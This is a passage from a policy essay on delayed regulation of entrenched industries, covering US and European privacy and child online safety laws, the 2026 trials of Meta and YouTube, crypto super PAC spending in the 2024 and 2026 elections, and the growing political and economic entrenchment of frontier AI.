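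In October 2001 a new chairman, Timothy Muris, dropped the request. He said it was too soon to recommend a broad law and promised to enforce existing ones more vigorously. A Senate committee approved a privacy bill the next year, but it never reached a floor vote.

Industry power does not explain this first failure well. Online advertising in the United States was worth about $8 billion in 2000, and Google's revenue in 2001 was less than $100 million. Trade groups did argue for self-regulation, but a new president had also taken office, Muris doubted that Congress could write a workable law, and the attacks of 11 September had turned attention from privacy to security. In 2000 there was also clearer evidence of careless data handling than of harm, so a government following the option model could have defended waiting.

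The FTC kept its general power over unfair and deceptive practices, and in 2019 it fined Facebook $5 billion for breaking an earlier privacy agreement. This supports Rinehart's point that existing powers make waiting less risky. However, such cases depend mostly on a company breaking its own promises, so they are harder to bring against companies that promise little.

### Federal bills since 2022

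The American Data Privacy and Protection Act came closest to passing. A House committee approved it 53 to 2 in July 2022. It would have limited companies to the data they needed and, after two years, let people sue over some violations. It would also have overridden most state privacy laws. Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House and a Californian, objected that it offered less protection than California's law. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, thought its enforcement too weak. The full House never voted on it.

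Cantwell helped write the next attempt, the American Privacy Rights Act of 2024. This time Republican leaders in the House objected, and civil rights groups withdrew their support after the sponsors removed protections against discrimination. In June the committee's chair cancelled a meeting on the bill just before it was due to start.

Both bills were disputed on the same two points, whether federal law should override state laws and whether people could sue companies themselves. Businesses want one national rule and no private lawsuits. Many Democrats will accept a federal override only if the federal rule is at least as strong as the strongest state law. Each new state law makes a compromise harder, because more people have protection to lose. Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) describes the latest Republican proposal, the SECURE Data Act, which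 would override related laws in the 22 states that have them and leave enforcement to the FTC and state attorneys general. Democrats on the committee oppose the bill over both the override and the lack of private lawsuits.

The Kids Online Safety Act, first introduced in 2022, would give platforms a *duty of care*, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harms such as eating disorders and compulsive use among minors. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in July 2024, but House leaders, who raised concerns about free speech, did not bring it to a vote.

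In June 2026 the House passed its own package, the KIDS Act, 267 to 117. It requires "reasonable policies" against a shorter list of harms, including sexual exploitation and drug sales, and lets states adopt stricter laws, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). In August the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved a package that kept the duty of care, as Birnbaum (2026) reported in *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*.

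Members of both chambers treat the duty of care as a red line. Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026) adds that Senator Rand Paul blocked an attempt to pass the Senate bill by unanimous consent. By mid-November, online safety campaigners hoped to use the annual defence bill, which had to pass, to get legislation through. But Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, describes the measure attached to that bill as narrower. It would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms.

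Paul's objection alone does not explain the delay. The Senate bill has 76 co-sponsors, well above the 60 votes needed to end debate, so Senate leaders could overcome his objection by spending floor time on the bill. They would still need an agreement with the House.

### Money and other obstacles

Facebook, now Meta, reported spending about $200,000 on federal lobbying in 2009, $24.4 million in 2024 and about $26 million in 2025. These totals cover every subject the company lobbied on, including taxes and AI, and don't show what the money achieved. The Senate's 91–3 vote came in a year when Meta spent more on lobbying than it ever had before. As with derivatives, lobbying is more likely to matter when a few leaders decide which bill gets a vote.

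The industry prefers the House bill to the Senate's. Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) quotes NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, calling the House bill an improvement on the Senate's "disastrous censorship regime". But NetChoice thinks both bills are unconstitutional, and some of the companies' usual critics agree with part of its case. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, fears that platforms will demand identity documents or facial scans to work out who is a minor. It opposes the House package in *The House Passed The KIDS Act—The Senate Should Reject It* (McKinney, 2026).

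These objections have legal force in the United States because the First Amendment limits how the government can regulate speech. A platform with a duty to prevent depression among teenagers might remove lawful posts about depression. Courts have blocked several state laws on children's use of social media, so even a Congress free of industry influence would have to draft carefully. The two chambers' rival bills, the dispute over preemption and the constitutional risk could explain most of the delay. Industry pressure probably makes all three harder to resolve, but no study of the recent bills has separated its effect from theirs.

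### State laws and the trials of 2026

California, home to Meta and Google, passed the first general state privacy law in 2018. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, had gathered enough signatures to put a stricter measure on the ballot and offered to withdraw it if the legislature acted in time. Legislators passed the law unanimously within about a week. Companies disliked it but preferred it to a ballot measure, which would have been harder to amend. In 2020 voters strengthened the law and allowed only amendments that further its purpose. That year, Uber and Lyft also used a ballot measure to protect their own rule from amendment.

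Elsewhere, the companies had more influence over the content of privacy laws. Reuters reported in 2021 that an Amazon lobbyist had supplied the first draft of Virginia's privacy law, which many other states later used as a model. The Virginia law does not let individuals sue companies for violating it.

In 2008, before there was much of an industry to resist, Illinois required companies to get consent before collecting fingerprints or face scans, and it let people sue over violations. Facebook later agreed to pay $650 million to settle a case over its photo-tagging tool. The consent requirement has survived, but in 2024 the legislature sharply reduced the damages that companies could face for repeated scans of the same person.

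Lawyers for young users got around Section 230 by suing over how companies designed their products instead of what users posted. On 24 March 2026 a New Mexico jury imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta after finding that its platforms harmed children's mental health, according to AP's *What's next in social media legal battles* (2026). The next day, in a test case for about 1,600 plaintiffs in California, a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a young woman who said that Instagram and YouTube had addicted her.

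MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that the trial judge upheld the Los Angeles verdict in June. The companies appealed in July, according to KSTE's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026). Much depends on whether higher courts accept the distinction between design and content, because Section 230, according to Newsday, still protects companies from liability for the posts themselves.

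On 26 August 2026, a week into the federal trial of a larger case in Oakland, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion, about one month of its 2025 revenue, to settle claims by 47 states. The company also agreed to cap minors' daily use, stop notifications during school hours, check ages and limit features such as "like" counts, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*. The states had sought around $200 billion, according to AP's *Meta Reaches $17B Settlement With States Over Teen Social Media Addiction* (2026).

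As with tobacco, state lawsuits achieved something that Congress had not. In September 2025 a federal appeals court had let California enforce most of the disputed parts of its law on addictive feeds but blocked, on constitutional grounds, its restriction on showing minors "like" counts. Meta voluntarily accepted limits on those counts in its settlement. But a settlement binds only the company that signs it, and Roll Call's *Kids law needed beyond Meta settlement, backers say* (2026) reports that supporters of the federal bills still considered legislation necessary.

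The verdicts do not settle the scientific question, because a jury can decide that a product injured one person without establishing its average effect on millions. In 2023 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that research did not show that social media was changing adolescents' health across the population, though it found potential for harm. Legislators considering age limits therefore have less certain evidence than Congress had about cigarettes in 1964, and a stronger case for waiting to learn more.

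### Strict rules in Europe and Australia

The European Union had regulated personal data since 1995, but its General Data Protection Regulation added much larger penalties. A company needs a legal basis, such as consent, to use someone's data, and people can ask to see or delete what it holds. In 2018, when the regulation took effect, Facebook and Alphabet, Google's parent company, had combined revenue of more than $190 billion.

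Two laws followed in 2022. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks such as harm to minors, and it bans platforms from using profiles to target advertising at minors. The Digital Markets Act applies to *gatekeepers*, companies whose services many businesses need to reach customers. A gatekeeper may not rank its own products above rivals', and it needs users' consent to combine their personal data from different services.

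| Law | Applied from | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation | May 2018 | 4% of worldwide annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is higher |
| Digital Services Act | August 2023 for the first large platforms | 6% of worldwide annual revenue |
| Digital Markets Act | March 2024 for the first gatekeepers | 10% of worldwide annual revenue, or 20% for repeat offences |
| Australia's minimum-age law | December 2025 | A$49.5 million |

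The companies lost despite spending heavily on lobbying. In 2021, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted at least €97 million a year of technology lobbying in Brussels. The European Parliament approved the Digital Markets Act in July 2022 by 588 votes to 11.

Australia moved faster. In November 2024 its parliament took just over a week to pass a law requiring platforms to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from having accounts. Children and parents face no penalties. The law took effect on 10 December 2025 and covers services including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube.

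By mid-January 2026 the companies had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, according to Australia's online safety regulator. The country has only about 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15, so many must have had several accounts, and some accounts may have been inactive. The removals are good evidence that large companies will comply at scale. It is hard to infer from them how many children stopped using social media, since children can give a false age, borrow an account or watch some videos without logging in. Measuring any effect on sleep or mental health would require following children over time and comparing them with similar children elsewhere.

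Australia's law has influenced the American debate, but Congress has not copied it. In September 2026 a House subcommittee replaced a proposed social media ban for under-16s with a requirement that parents consent to data processing. Roll Call's *Panel punts kids’ social media ban for data consent mandate* (2026) reports that the sponsor, Erin Houchin, cited Australia as a reason to reconsider a ban later but wanted to "legislate where consensus exists".

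### Entrenchment varies from place to place

Meta and Google were as widely used in much of Europe and Australia as in many other rich countries, and they had the money to lobby there. But they had fewer workers, shareholders and political allies there than in the United States. Of the first six gatekeepers the European Commission named, five were American and one was Chinese. European publishers and app developers, who depended on them, lobbied for stricter rules.

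The political scientists Nikhil Kalyanpur and Abraham Newman argued in 2019 that being foreign weakened American companies once the public was paying attention. The companies had worked with European businesses against the data protection regulation. That alliance became harder to sustain after Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 how US intelligence agencies obtained data from technology companies. On this account, a scandal does more damage to an industry that has few local defenders and is therefore less entrenched.

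Enforcement of the regulation provides similar evidence. Ireland's data protection authority leads most cases against Meta and Google because both companies have their European headquarters in Dublin, where they employ thousands of people. In 2021 the authority fined WhatsApp, which Meta owns, €225 million after other countries' regulators objected to its proposed fine of €30–50 million. In 2023 it fined Meta €1.2 billion for transferring data to the United States, but only because a board of European regulators overruled its decision not to impose a fine. Some of these disputes concerned points of law, so they do not prove that Ireland was protecting a local employer.

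Heavy use did not protect TikTok from regulation in the United States, where it had about 170 million users. In March 2024 the app, then owned by China's ByteDance, urged its users to phone Congress, much as Uber had used its app against New York's mayor. A House committee voted 50 to 0 that same day for a bill to force TikTok's sale, and the bill became law within seven weeks. TikTok's lack of domestic allies may explain the speed, but national security fears may explain it just as well. President Trump then postponed enforcement for about a year, until a group of mainly American investors took control of the US business in January 2026.

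California, the companies' home, is the main exception. It passed the strongest general state privacy law because one wealthy campaigner could use the ballot to bypass the legislature. Political institutions in Europe and the United States also differ in ways unrelated to the industry. Most EU laws need a large majority of member states but not unanimity, and no European court applies the First Amendment. There are too few jurisdictions to separate these causes reliably, but the comparison does show that a company's worldwide size alone does not close the option to regulate.

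A company with a weak local base can still resist regulation. When Australia was about to make Facebook pay publishers for news in February 2021, the company blocked news for its Australian users, and the government amended the bill within days. Companies can also get help from their home government. In June 2025, Canada cancelled a tax on digital services the day before the first payments were due, after Trump broke off trade talks over it. Entrenchment in Washington may therefore limit the choices of a country that depends on American trade.

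### What the late rules changed

The data protection regulation initially strengthened the largest companies relative to smaller rivals. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked which outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics companies, more than 27,000 websites used. In the week after the regulation took effect, use of these suppliers fell by 15 percent for visitors from the EU. Websites were more likely to keep the big suppliers, especially those owned by Google and Facebook, so market concentration rose by 17 percent. Both changes had faded overall by the end of 2018, though they lasted longer in advertising.

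The effect on new products seems to have been larger. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They estimated that the regulation led about a third of available apps to leave and halved the number of new ones. Many of the apps that left had few users, but developers cannot easily predict which new app will succeed. Because the regulation applied to the whole EU at once and many developers sell worldwide, the study has no clean comparison group, and other causes may explain part of the fall.

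Adopting strict privacy rules earlier would also have had drawbacks. Avi Goldfarb and Catherine Tucker found that after European countries applied an earlier set of online privacy rules in the 2000s, banner advertisements there became about 65 percent less effective at raising people's stated intention to buy. An American law in 2001 might have prevented years of intrusive data collection, but it might also have slowed the growth of the free services that advertising paid for. Europe's earlier rules may also have helped keep its own technology companies small, in which case the weak local industry of 2018 was partly a result of regulating early.

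The Digital Markets Act directly targets market structure. It has forced Apple to allow rival app stores on iPhones in the EU and to show users a choice of browsers. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million for stopping developers from telling customers about cheaper offers elsewhere, and Meta €200 million for making users choose between paying and accepting personalised advertising. Each fine was below 0.2 percent of the company's annual revenue, while the act allows up to 10 percent. Meta agreed to offer Europeans an option with less personalised advertising from January 2026. Small browser makers reported many new users after the choice screens appeared, but Google still handled about nine in ten European searches more than a year after the act began to apply to it.

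## Cryptocurrency and election spending, 2022 to 2026

A cryptocurrency is a digital token that people can transfer without a bank, because a network of computers keeps a shared record of who owns what. In November 2022 FTX, one of the largest exchanges for trading such tokens, collapsed. Scandals had strengthened the car safety bill in 1966 and led to the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, but the FTX collapse didn't lead to a strict law. Congress passed no cryptocurrency law for more than two and a half years, and then passed one that the industry had asked for.

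### FTX and enforcement without a new law

FTX's troubles began when the trade publication CoinDesk published a balance sheet of Alameda Research, a trading firm also founded by FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. According to Fortune (2024), Alameda seemed to rely heavily on a token that FTX had created, and details later emerged that FTX had passed customers' deposits to Alameda to cover its losses. A judge sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison in March 2024. He had taken billions of dollars from customers and defrauded investors of more than $1.7 billion, according to *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced To 25 Years In Prison*, a statement by federal prosecutors in New York.

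The industry was unusually weak when the scandal broke. The total value of cryptocurrencies had fallen from nearly $3 trillion a year earlier to less than $1 trillion. Bankman-Fried had been the industry's best-known advocate in Washington and one of the largest donors in the 2022 elections, and he was under arrest by mid-December. If entrenchment had been the only obstacle to a strict law, this would have been a good time to pass one.

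But Bankman-Fried had backed the leading Senate bill, which would have put much of the market under the CFTC, and his fall discredited the bill. Prosecutors could also convict him without a new law, since stealing customers' money was already a crime. The industry's critics were not sure they wanted a new law either. Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC, argued that most tokens were securities, a legal category that includes shares and bonds, so his agency's rules already covered them. The industry wanted Congress to decide otherwise. Legislators who favoured strict rules had little reason to start a negotiation that might end with weaker ones.

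Gensler therefore relied on lawsuits. In June 2023 the SEC sued Binance and Coinbase, two of the largest exchanges, for operating without registering. Judges disagreed about when a token counts as a security, but the cases put heavy pressure on the companies. The cases also depended on Gensler's reading of old statutes, and he would leave office if the presidency changed hands.

### Fairshake's method in 2024

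The industry responded with Fairshake, a *super PAC*, which is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Fairshake started in 2023, so it does not explain why Congress did nothing right after FTX failed. Its main backers are Coinbase, the cryptocurrency company Ripple and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Fairshake and its affiliates spent more than $100 million on candidates from both parties in the 2024 elections, according to the Washington Examiner's *Crypto PACs still targeting Sherrod Brown even after he softened criticism*.

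The largest sums went to attacks on a few candidates. Fairshake spent about $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary, and its affiliates spent $40 million to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. Most of the advertisements did not mention cryptocurrency. Fairshake could pursue an issue that few voters thought about, whereas Uber had needed its passengers to care about the rule it was fighting.

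Both critics lost, and the industry claimed credit. Fairshake said of Brown that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate". Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career". Axios' *Sherrod Brown challenges crypto PACs to rematch in Senate bid* (2025) reports that the Republican senator Tim Scott thanked an industry conference for "getting rid of Sherrod Brown".

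Brown's defeat is weaker evidence of the industry's influence than some have suggested. He did much better than his party's presidential candidate, losing by less than four points in a state that Donald Trump carried by 11. In a race that close, the industry's $40 million may have made the difference, but so may many other things.

Fairshake also claimed a win rate of 91 percent in 2024. It had given many smaller sums to candidates who were almost certain to win, a practice that the technology writer Molly White calls "back the winners". White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, examined a similar list, the 39 candidates endorsed by Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group linked to Coinbase. Forecasts had given 27 of them at least a 90 percent chance of winning, and another five at least 75 percent. If those candidates had only the minimum chance in their range,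 and the other seven had a 50 percent chance, about 32 of the 39 would have won without help.

A high win rate is therefore weak evidence about whether the money changed results. It is equally weak evidence about influence in Congress, because a safe incumbent may still be grateful for a donation-funded advertisement or may want to avoid being the next target.

### A new law and fewer lawsuits

The first big result was the GENIUS Act, which Trump signed in July 2025. It covers *stablecoins*, tokens meant to hold a constant value, usually one dollar. Issuers must hold a dollar of cash, short-term government debt or similar assets for every dollar of tokens, and publish monthly reports on these reserves. If an issuer fails, holders have first claim on the reserves. Under the act, approved stablecoins are neither securities nor commodities, which keeps them largely outside the authority of the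 SEC and CFTC.

The Senate passed the act by 68 votes to 30, with 18 Democrats in favour. Fear of Fairshake may have influenced some of them. Fairshake had $141 million on hand by that July, more than it had spent in the whole 2024 cycle, according to The Land, an Ohio news outlet. But there was also a good case for the law on its merits, so we cannot tell from the votes how much the fear mattered.

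Enforcement changed without any vote in Congress. Under Paul Atkins, whom Trump chose to run the SEC, the agency abandoned many of Gensler's cases. Cornerstone Research's *SEC Cryptocurrency Enforcement Declined in First Year of Atkins Administration* counts 13 new cryptocurrency actions in 2025, down from 33 in 2024. Gensler brought five of the 13 before he left in January, and the eight brought under Atkins all alleged fraud. Chernin's *SEC Cryptocurrency Enforcement* reports that penalties fell to $142 million, less than 3 percent of the 2024 total. That comparison exaggerates the change because one settlement of about $4.5 billion with Terraform Labs, the company behind a failed stablecoin, made up most of the 2024 total.

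Some of the retreat will be hard to reverse. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2026) notes that the SEC dismissed some of the cases "with prejudice", which means it cannot bring the same claims again. A future chair could still sue over later conduct.

The industry's larger goal was the Clarity Act, a bill of more than 600 pages that would divide oversight of the cryptocurrency market between the SEC and the CFTC. The House passed a version in July 2025. According to NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026), the bill would have given most of the control to the far smaller CFTC, and critics saw this as a way to avoid close scrutiny. Industry executives denied that. Coinbase's vice chair, Ryan VanGrack, pointed out that tens of millions of Americans were investing in products without clear oversight.

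On 15 September 2026 the Senate voted 49 to 50 on the bill, which needed 60 votes to advance. CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026) reports that every Democrat and four Republicans voted no. Many Democrats wanted stronger limits on the president's family profiting from cryptocurrency. The industry also faced rich opponents, the banks, which feared that rewards paid on stablecoins would draw away their deposits. As in Stigler's example of railways and trucks, an established industry helped hold back a newer one.

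Any bill that has not passed by 3 January 2027 dies with the current Congress. In mid-November, Daodu thought the CLARITY Act was unlikely to pass in time (*Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*, 2026). House Democrats were already discussing a broader bill of their own for the next Congress.

### Whether a law the industry wants closes the window

Stigler would expect an industry to seek rules that suit it. A weak law can make a strong one less likely, because legislators may feel that they have dealt with the problem, and because companies build businesses around the new rules and then, as Coate and Morris's model predicts, fight harder to keep them. The 1965 cigarette act and the 2000 derivatives act both explicitly ruled out stricter regulation.

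The GENIUS Act partly fits this pattern, because it limits what the SEC can do about stablecoins. But it also specifies what must back a stablecoin, which no federal law did before 2025. In March 2023, the issuer of USDC, one of the largest stablecoins, disclosed that $3.3 billion of its reserves were stuck in the failed Silicon Valley Bank, and the token briefly fell below 90 cents. Regulators can now set standards for how issuers spread their reserves, and can later tighten those standards without another vote in Congress.

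The worked example shows when a weak rule is worth having. Suppose the chance of getting the full rule later is 0.5, so that waiting is worth 12. A weak rule now would cost 4 and prevent a fifth of the damage in both periods, so by itself it is worth 0.4 × 24 − 4 = 5.6. The full rule could still follow, but it would have only 80 of second-period damage left to prevent, at a cost of 40. The option to adopt it is therefore worth 0.4 × 40 = 16, multiplied by the probability that it is adopted. If that probability is 0.4, the weak rule and the remaining option are together worth 12, the same as waiting. A government should therefore accept the weak rule unless it expects doing so to cut the chance of a full rule from 0.5 to below 0.4.

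The Clarity Act would have removed more regulatory power than the 2025 stablecoin law did. Stablecoin issuers had faced little federal regulation before 2025, but the SEC already claimed broad authority over other tokens, even though it had stopped using much of it. The bill would have given the SEC narrower authority, and a later Congress would probably have needed 60 Senate votes to restore the broader version. Because the bill failed, a future SEC chair can still claim the broader authority. Regulation can also still change with control of the White House, as NPR points out.

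### The 2026 elections

Fairshake started 2026 with $193 million, according to The Texas Tribune (2026), so its threat was near its strongest in September, seven weeks before an election, when every Senate Democrat voted against the Clarity Act. Even before it had lost any race in November, the fund had failed to keep the support of the 18 Democrats who had voted for the GENIUS Act.

Brown was running in Ohio for the seat that JD Vance had left to become vice president. His opponent was the Republican Jon Husted, who had voted for the GENIUS Act. *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that cryptocurrency super PACs spent more than $40 million supporting Husted and $24 million opposing Brown. The industry had never spent as much on a single race, but Brown won comfortably.

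Brown used the spending to appeal for donations. Brown (2026), in *The crypto crowd thinks they can buy this Senate seat*, told supporters that "Ohio is not for sale" and asked them for $2.5 million by that night. A week before the vote, Davis-Diver (2026), in *In Ohio, Crypto Revenge Spending Runs Into a Data Center Backlash*, suggested that technology money might do Husted more harm than good. The result is consistent with that but does not prove it, because Democrats did well nationwide and won both chambers of Congress.

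The industry and its critics described the overall results very differently. A Fairshake spokesman told an industry newsletter that the network had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, about 92 percent. White's fuller analysis, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), groups the races by how close they were.

| Fairshake's races in 2026, as White classes them | Races | Won | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
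| Its candidate was a clear or likely favourite | 74 | 74 | 100% |
| Competitive | 18 | 10 | 56% |
| Total | 92 | 84 | 91% |

Fairshake could have lost all 18 competitive races and still reported a win rate of 80 percent. About half of the $154.5 million it spent went to candidates who lost. White is a long-standing critic of the industry, and someone else might classify a few races differently, but that would not change her main point.

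Ten wins out of 18 is about what a coin toss would give. The money may still have had an effect, since a fund may spend most where its candidate is in trouble. The industry did better in primaries, where fewer people vote and candidates are less well known. Its super PACs spent $48.5 million on competitive primaries and runoffs, and $30.8 million of that backed winners. But they spent $10.3 million opposing Juliana Stratton in the Illinois Senate primary, and she will hold the seat in the next Congress. Fairshake lost three of four competitive general elections.

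It won the fourth, in Nebraska, where it spent about $13.5 million against the independent Dan Osborn. Its spokesman, Geoff Vetter, said the group was proud to have helped the Republican senator Pete Ricketts survive, and that members of Congress would have to choose whether to "protect consumers and American jobs or fight progress" (Lang and Price, 2026, *Crypto's midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins*). Ripple's chief legal officer, Stu Alderoty, said before the results that the industry's position had improved enormously in two years, which was true of both the law and its enforcement.

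### Fear as a source of power

A threat of election spending costs little as long as people believe it. Fairshake could attack two or three critics and leave hundreds of other legislators to infer that they could be targeted too. It had to spend money only when someone defied it, and each time it did, the spending became a public test of the threat.

Such a test can damage a group's reputation more than an earlier success helped it. Suppose legislators think it equally likely that the target of a huge advertising campaign loses 80 percent of the time or 50 percent of the time. One defeat raises their belief in the first possibility from 50 to 62 percent. If the next target wins, it falls to 39 percent, below the starting point. Careful legislators would change their minds less in both directions, because partisan leanings could also explain the results. Much of Fairshake's reputation rested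 on a result in Ohio, which leaned Republican in 2024, and the damage to it came in 2026, when the country leaned Democratic.

A threat also works only if the target can escape it by complying, and in 2026 targets often could not. Brown had softened his criticism of cryptocurrency before the campaign, but the industry attacked him anyway. Osborn had spoken well of it, but his opponent, Ricketts, sat on the Banking Committee. Industry groups helped elect the Alabama Democrat Shomari Figures in 2024, then spent more than $200,000 opposing him and supporting his opponent, but Figures won. Fairshake and its affiliates spent about $75 million supporting Republicans, $30 million supporting Democrats and $36 million opposing Democrats. Democrats therefore had less reason than in 2024 to expect anything in return for supporting the industry.

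The crypto industry's reputation for deciding elections lasted about two years, whereas the power that tobacco companies drew from smokers' dependence lasted for decades because no election result could remove it. The part of the closure rate λ that comes from fear of spending can therefore fall quickly, and a government that expects this has more reason to wait. That fear can also return, since the super PACs still had roughly $90 million after the election.

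Losing that fear does not by itself make regulation possible. Roberts (2026), in *The crypto world braces for Elizabeth Warren's return. Has anything changed?*, expects Elizabeth Warren, one of the industry's strongest critics, to chair the Senate Banking Committee from January, and Brown to chair the committee that oversees the CFTC. As chairs, they could hold hearings and demand documents. But Trump can veto a strict bill, and the regulators he appointed are likely to stay until his term ends. Roberts expects Warren's moves over the next year or two to be symbolic, though she may join the banks in trying to block or roll back banking licences for cryptocurrency companies.

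## Frontier AI and the US Congress

One election weakened the cryptocurrency industry's hold over Congress. Congress may find it harder to regain power over *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because some of the obstacles are technical. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide they need to, and that some of the losses would be nearly permanent.

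### Losses that a government could and could not reverse

Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to the most dangerous AI development. In his paper, he considers whether major governments could still impose strict enough limits if they came to see further development as too risky. He assumes they would do this through an international ban on training models with more than a set amount of computing power. Governments would move AI chips into monitored data centres and check that their rivals had done the same. Barnett lists 15 developments that could make this plan difficult or impossible, and rates how easily a government could undo each one.

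| Barnett's rating | Examples |
|---|---|
| Reversible | AI companies' political influence; states' refusal to accept inspections |
| Difficult to reverse | Society's dependence on AI and public support for it; the spread of chips that governments cannot track |
| Almost impossible to reverse | Algorithmic progress; the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model |

The ratings are Barnett's judgements, but the earlier cases make the first two plausible. A scandal weakened General Motors within weeks, while smokers' dependence on cigarettes for decades limited what Congress would consider. Barnett expects dependence on AI to grow as businesses, armed forces and households build it into their work. He adds that job losses or criminal misuse could turn the public against AI.

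Algorithmic progress means finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Barnett cites estimates that it cuts the computing power needed by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. No government can make researchers forget a better method, and if progress went far enough, someone could train a dangerous model on a single consumer chip. Deleting a dangerous model would not solve the problem either, because training leaves copies on many chips and a government could not prove to its rivals that it had destroyed them all. Only a few chips are needed to run a finished frontier model, even though training it may take 10,000 or more.

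In the worked example, the chance that the option to regulate survives, s, now depends on whether Congress would be willing to act later and whether a rule would still be technically workable. Suppose the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.5 respectively. If the two are independent, s is 0.3 and waiting is worth 7.2, less than the 8 from acting now. An election that raised the first probability to 0.8 would make waiting worth 9.6. But if the second fell below one third, acting now would be better even if Congress were certain to act later.

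This argument is strongest for the rules Barnett has in mind, which depend on comprehensive monitoring of training. He accepts that such monitoring matters less for policies based on legal liability or company reports. Congress could still require audits, or let victims sue, after algorithmic progress had made limits on computing power useless. Barnett thinks nobody could recognise a point of no return before passing it, so he recommends cheap early steps, such as tracking chips and making companies report incidents. These steps resemble Winter and Bullock's proposals for keeping options open.

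### Users, investment and government contracts

By most measures the industry is entrenching itself quickly. OpenAI's ChatGPT had close to a billion weekly users in July 2026, less than four years after its launch (Hess, 2026, *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*). The company had $10 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, though it was still far from making a profit (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*).

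Growth has not been smooth, however. OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion users by the end of 2025. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that annualized revenue had not risen for two months and that quarterly performance was nearly 20 percent below the company's projections.

Investors have staked much more on AI than it currently earns in revenue. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent roughly $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, much of it on data centres, and early in 2026 they planned to spend about $650 billion that year. At the end of 2025, seven technology companies made up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, an NPR report, attributes most of the stock market's gains in recent years to the AI industry.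 A rule that sharply lowered expectations for AI could therefore shrink many Americans' retirement savings, which would raise the later cost of the rule (c in the earlier formula). But the seven companies also sell products such as advertising, phones and office software, so only part of their value is at risk.

The federal government is also a customer. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI. Officials who rely on these systems have a reason to resist rules that might interrupt the supply, although a large buyer can also set its own conditions. The industry also has access to the White House, which gave the heads of Meta and Nvidia seats on its AI advisory council, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026).

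### Lobbying on AI and lobbying by AI companies

Other AI companies' lobbying totals, like Meta's, cover every subject, so the number of lobbyists who mention AI in their filings better shows the trend in AI lobbying. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), written for the consumer group Public Citizen, counts these lobbyists.

| Year | Lobbyists reporting work on AI issues | Share of all federal lobbyists |
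|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,311 | 11% |
| 2021 | 1,269 | 10% |
| 2022 | 1,332 | 11% |
| 2023 | 2,210 | 17% |
| 2024 | 3,101 | 24% |
| 2025 | 3,570 | 26% |

The growth in the number of AI lobbyists overstates the growth in opposition to safety rules. The count includes lobbying on data centres and driverless vehicles, and a lobbyist who raised AI once counts as much as one who worked only on AI. Companies and their trade groups did 82 percent of the hiring in 2025, but many of them use AI rather than develop it. Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*, a reprint of research by OpenSecrets, describes defence firms that lobbied for money to build AI into ships and drones.

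Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* estimates that lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. Two other well-known figures cover lobbying on all subjects, not just AI. Sludge (2026) reports that 11 large technology companies spent more than $105 million on lobbying in 2025, and OpenSecrets gives $503 million for health and financial firms that lobbied on AI.

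Lobbying by the specialist AI companies is growing fast from a small base. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia had no federal lobbyists four years ago. In the third quarter of 2026 they spent a combined $7.5 million or so on lobbying across all subjects, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). The newcomers could afford far more. OpenAI spent $1.2 million in the second quarter (Quartz, 2026), which was about 0.01 percent of its third-quarter revenue.

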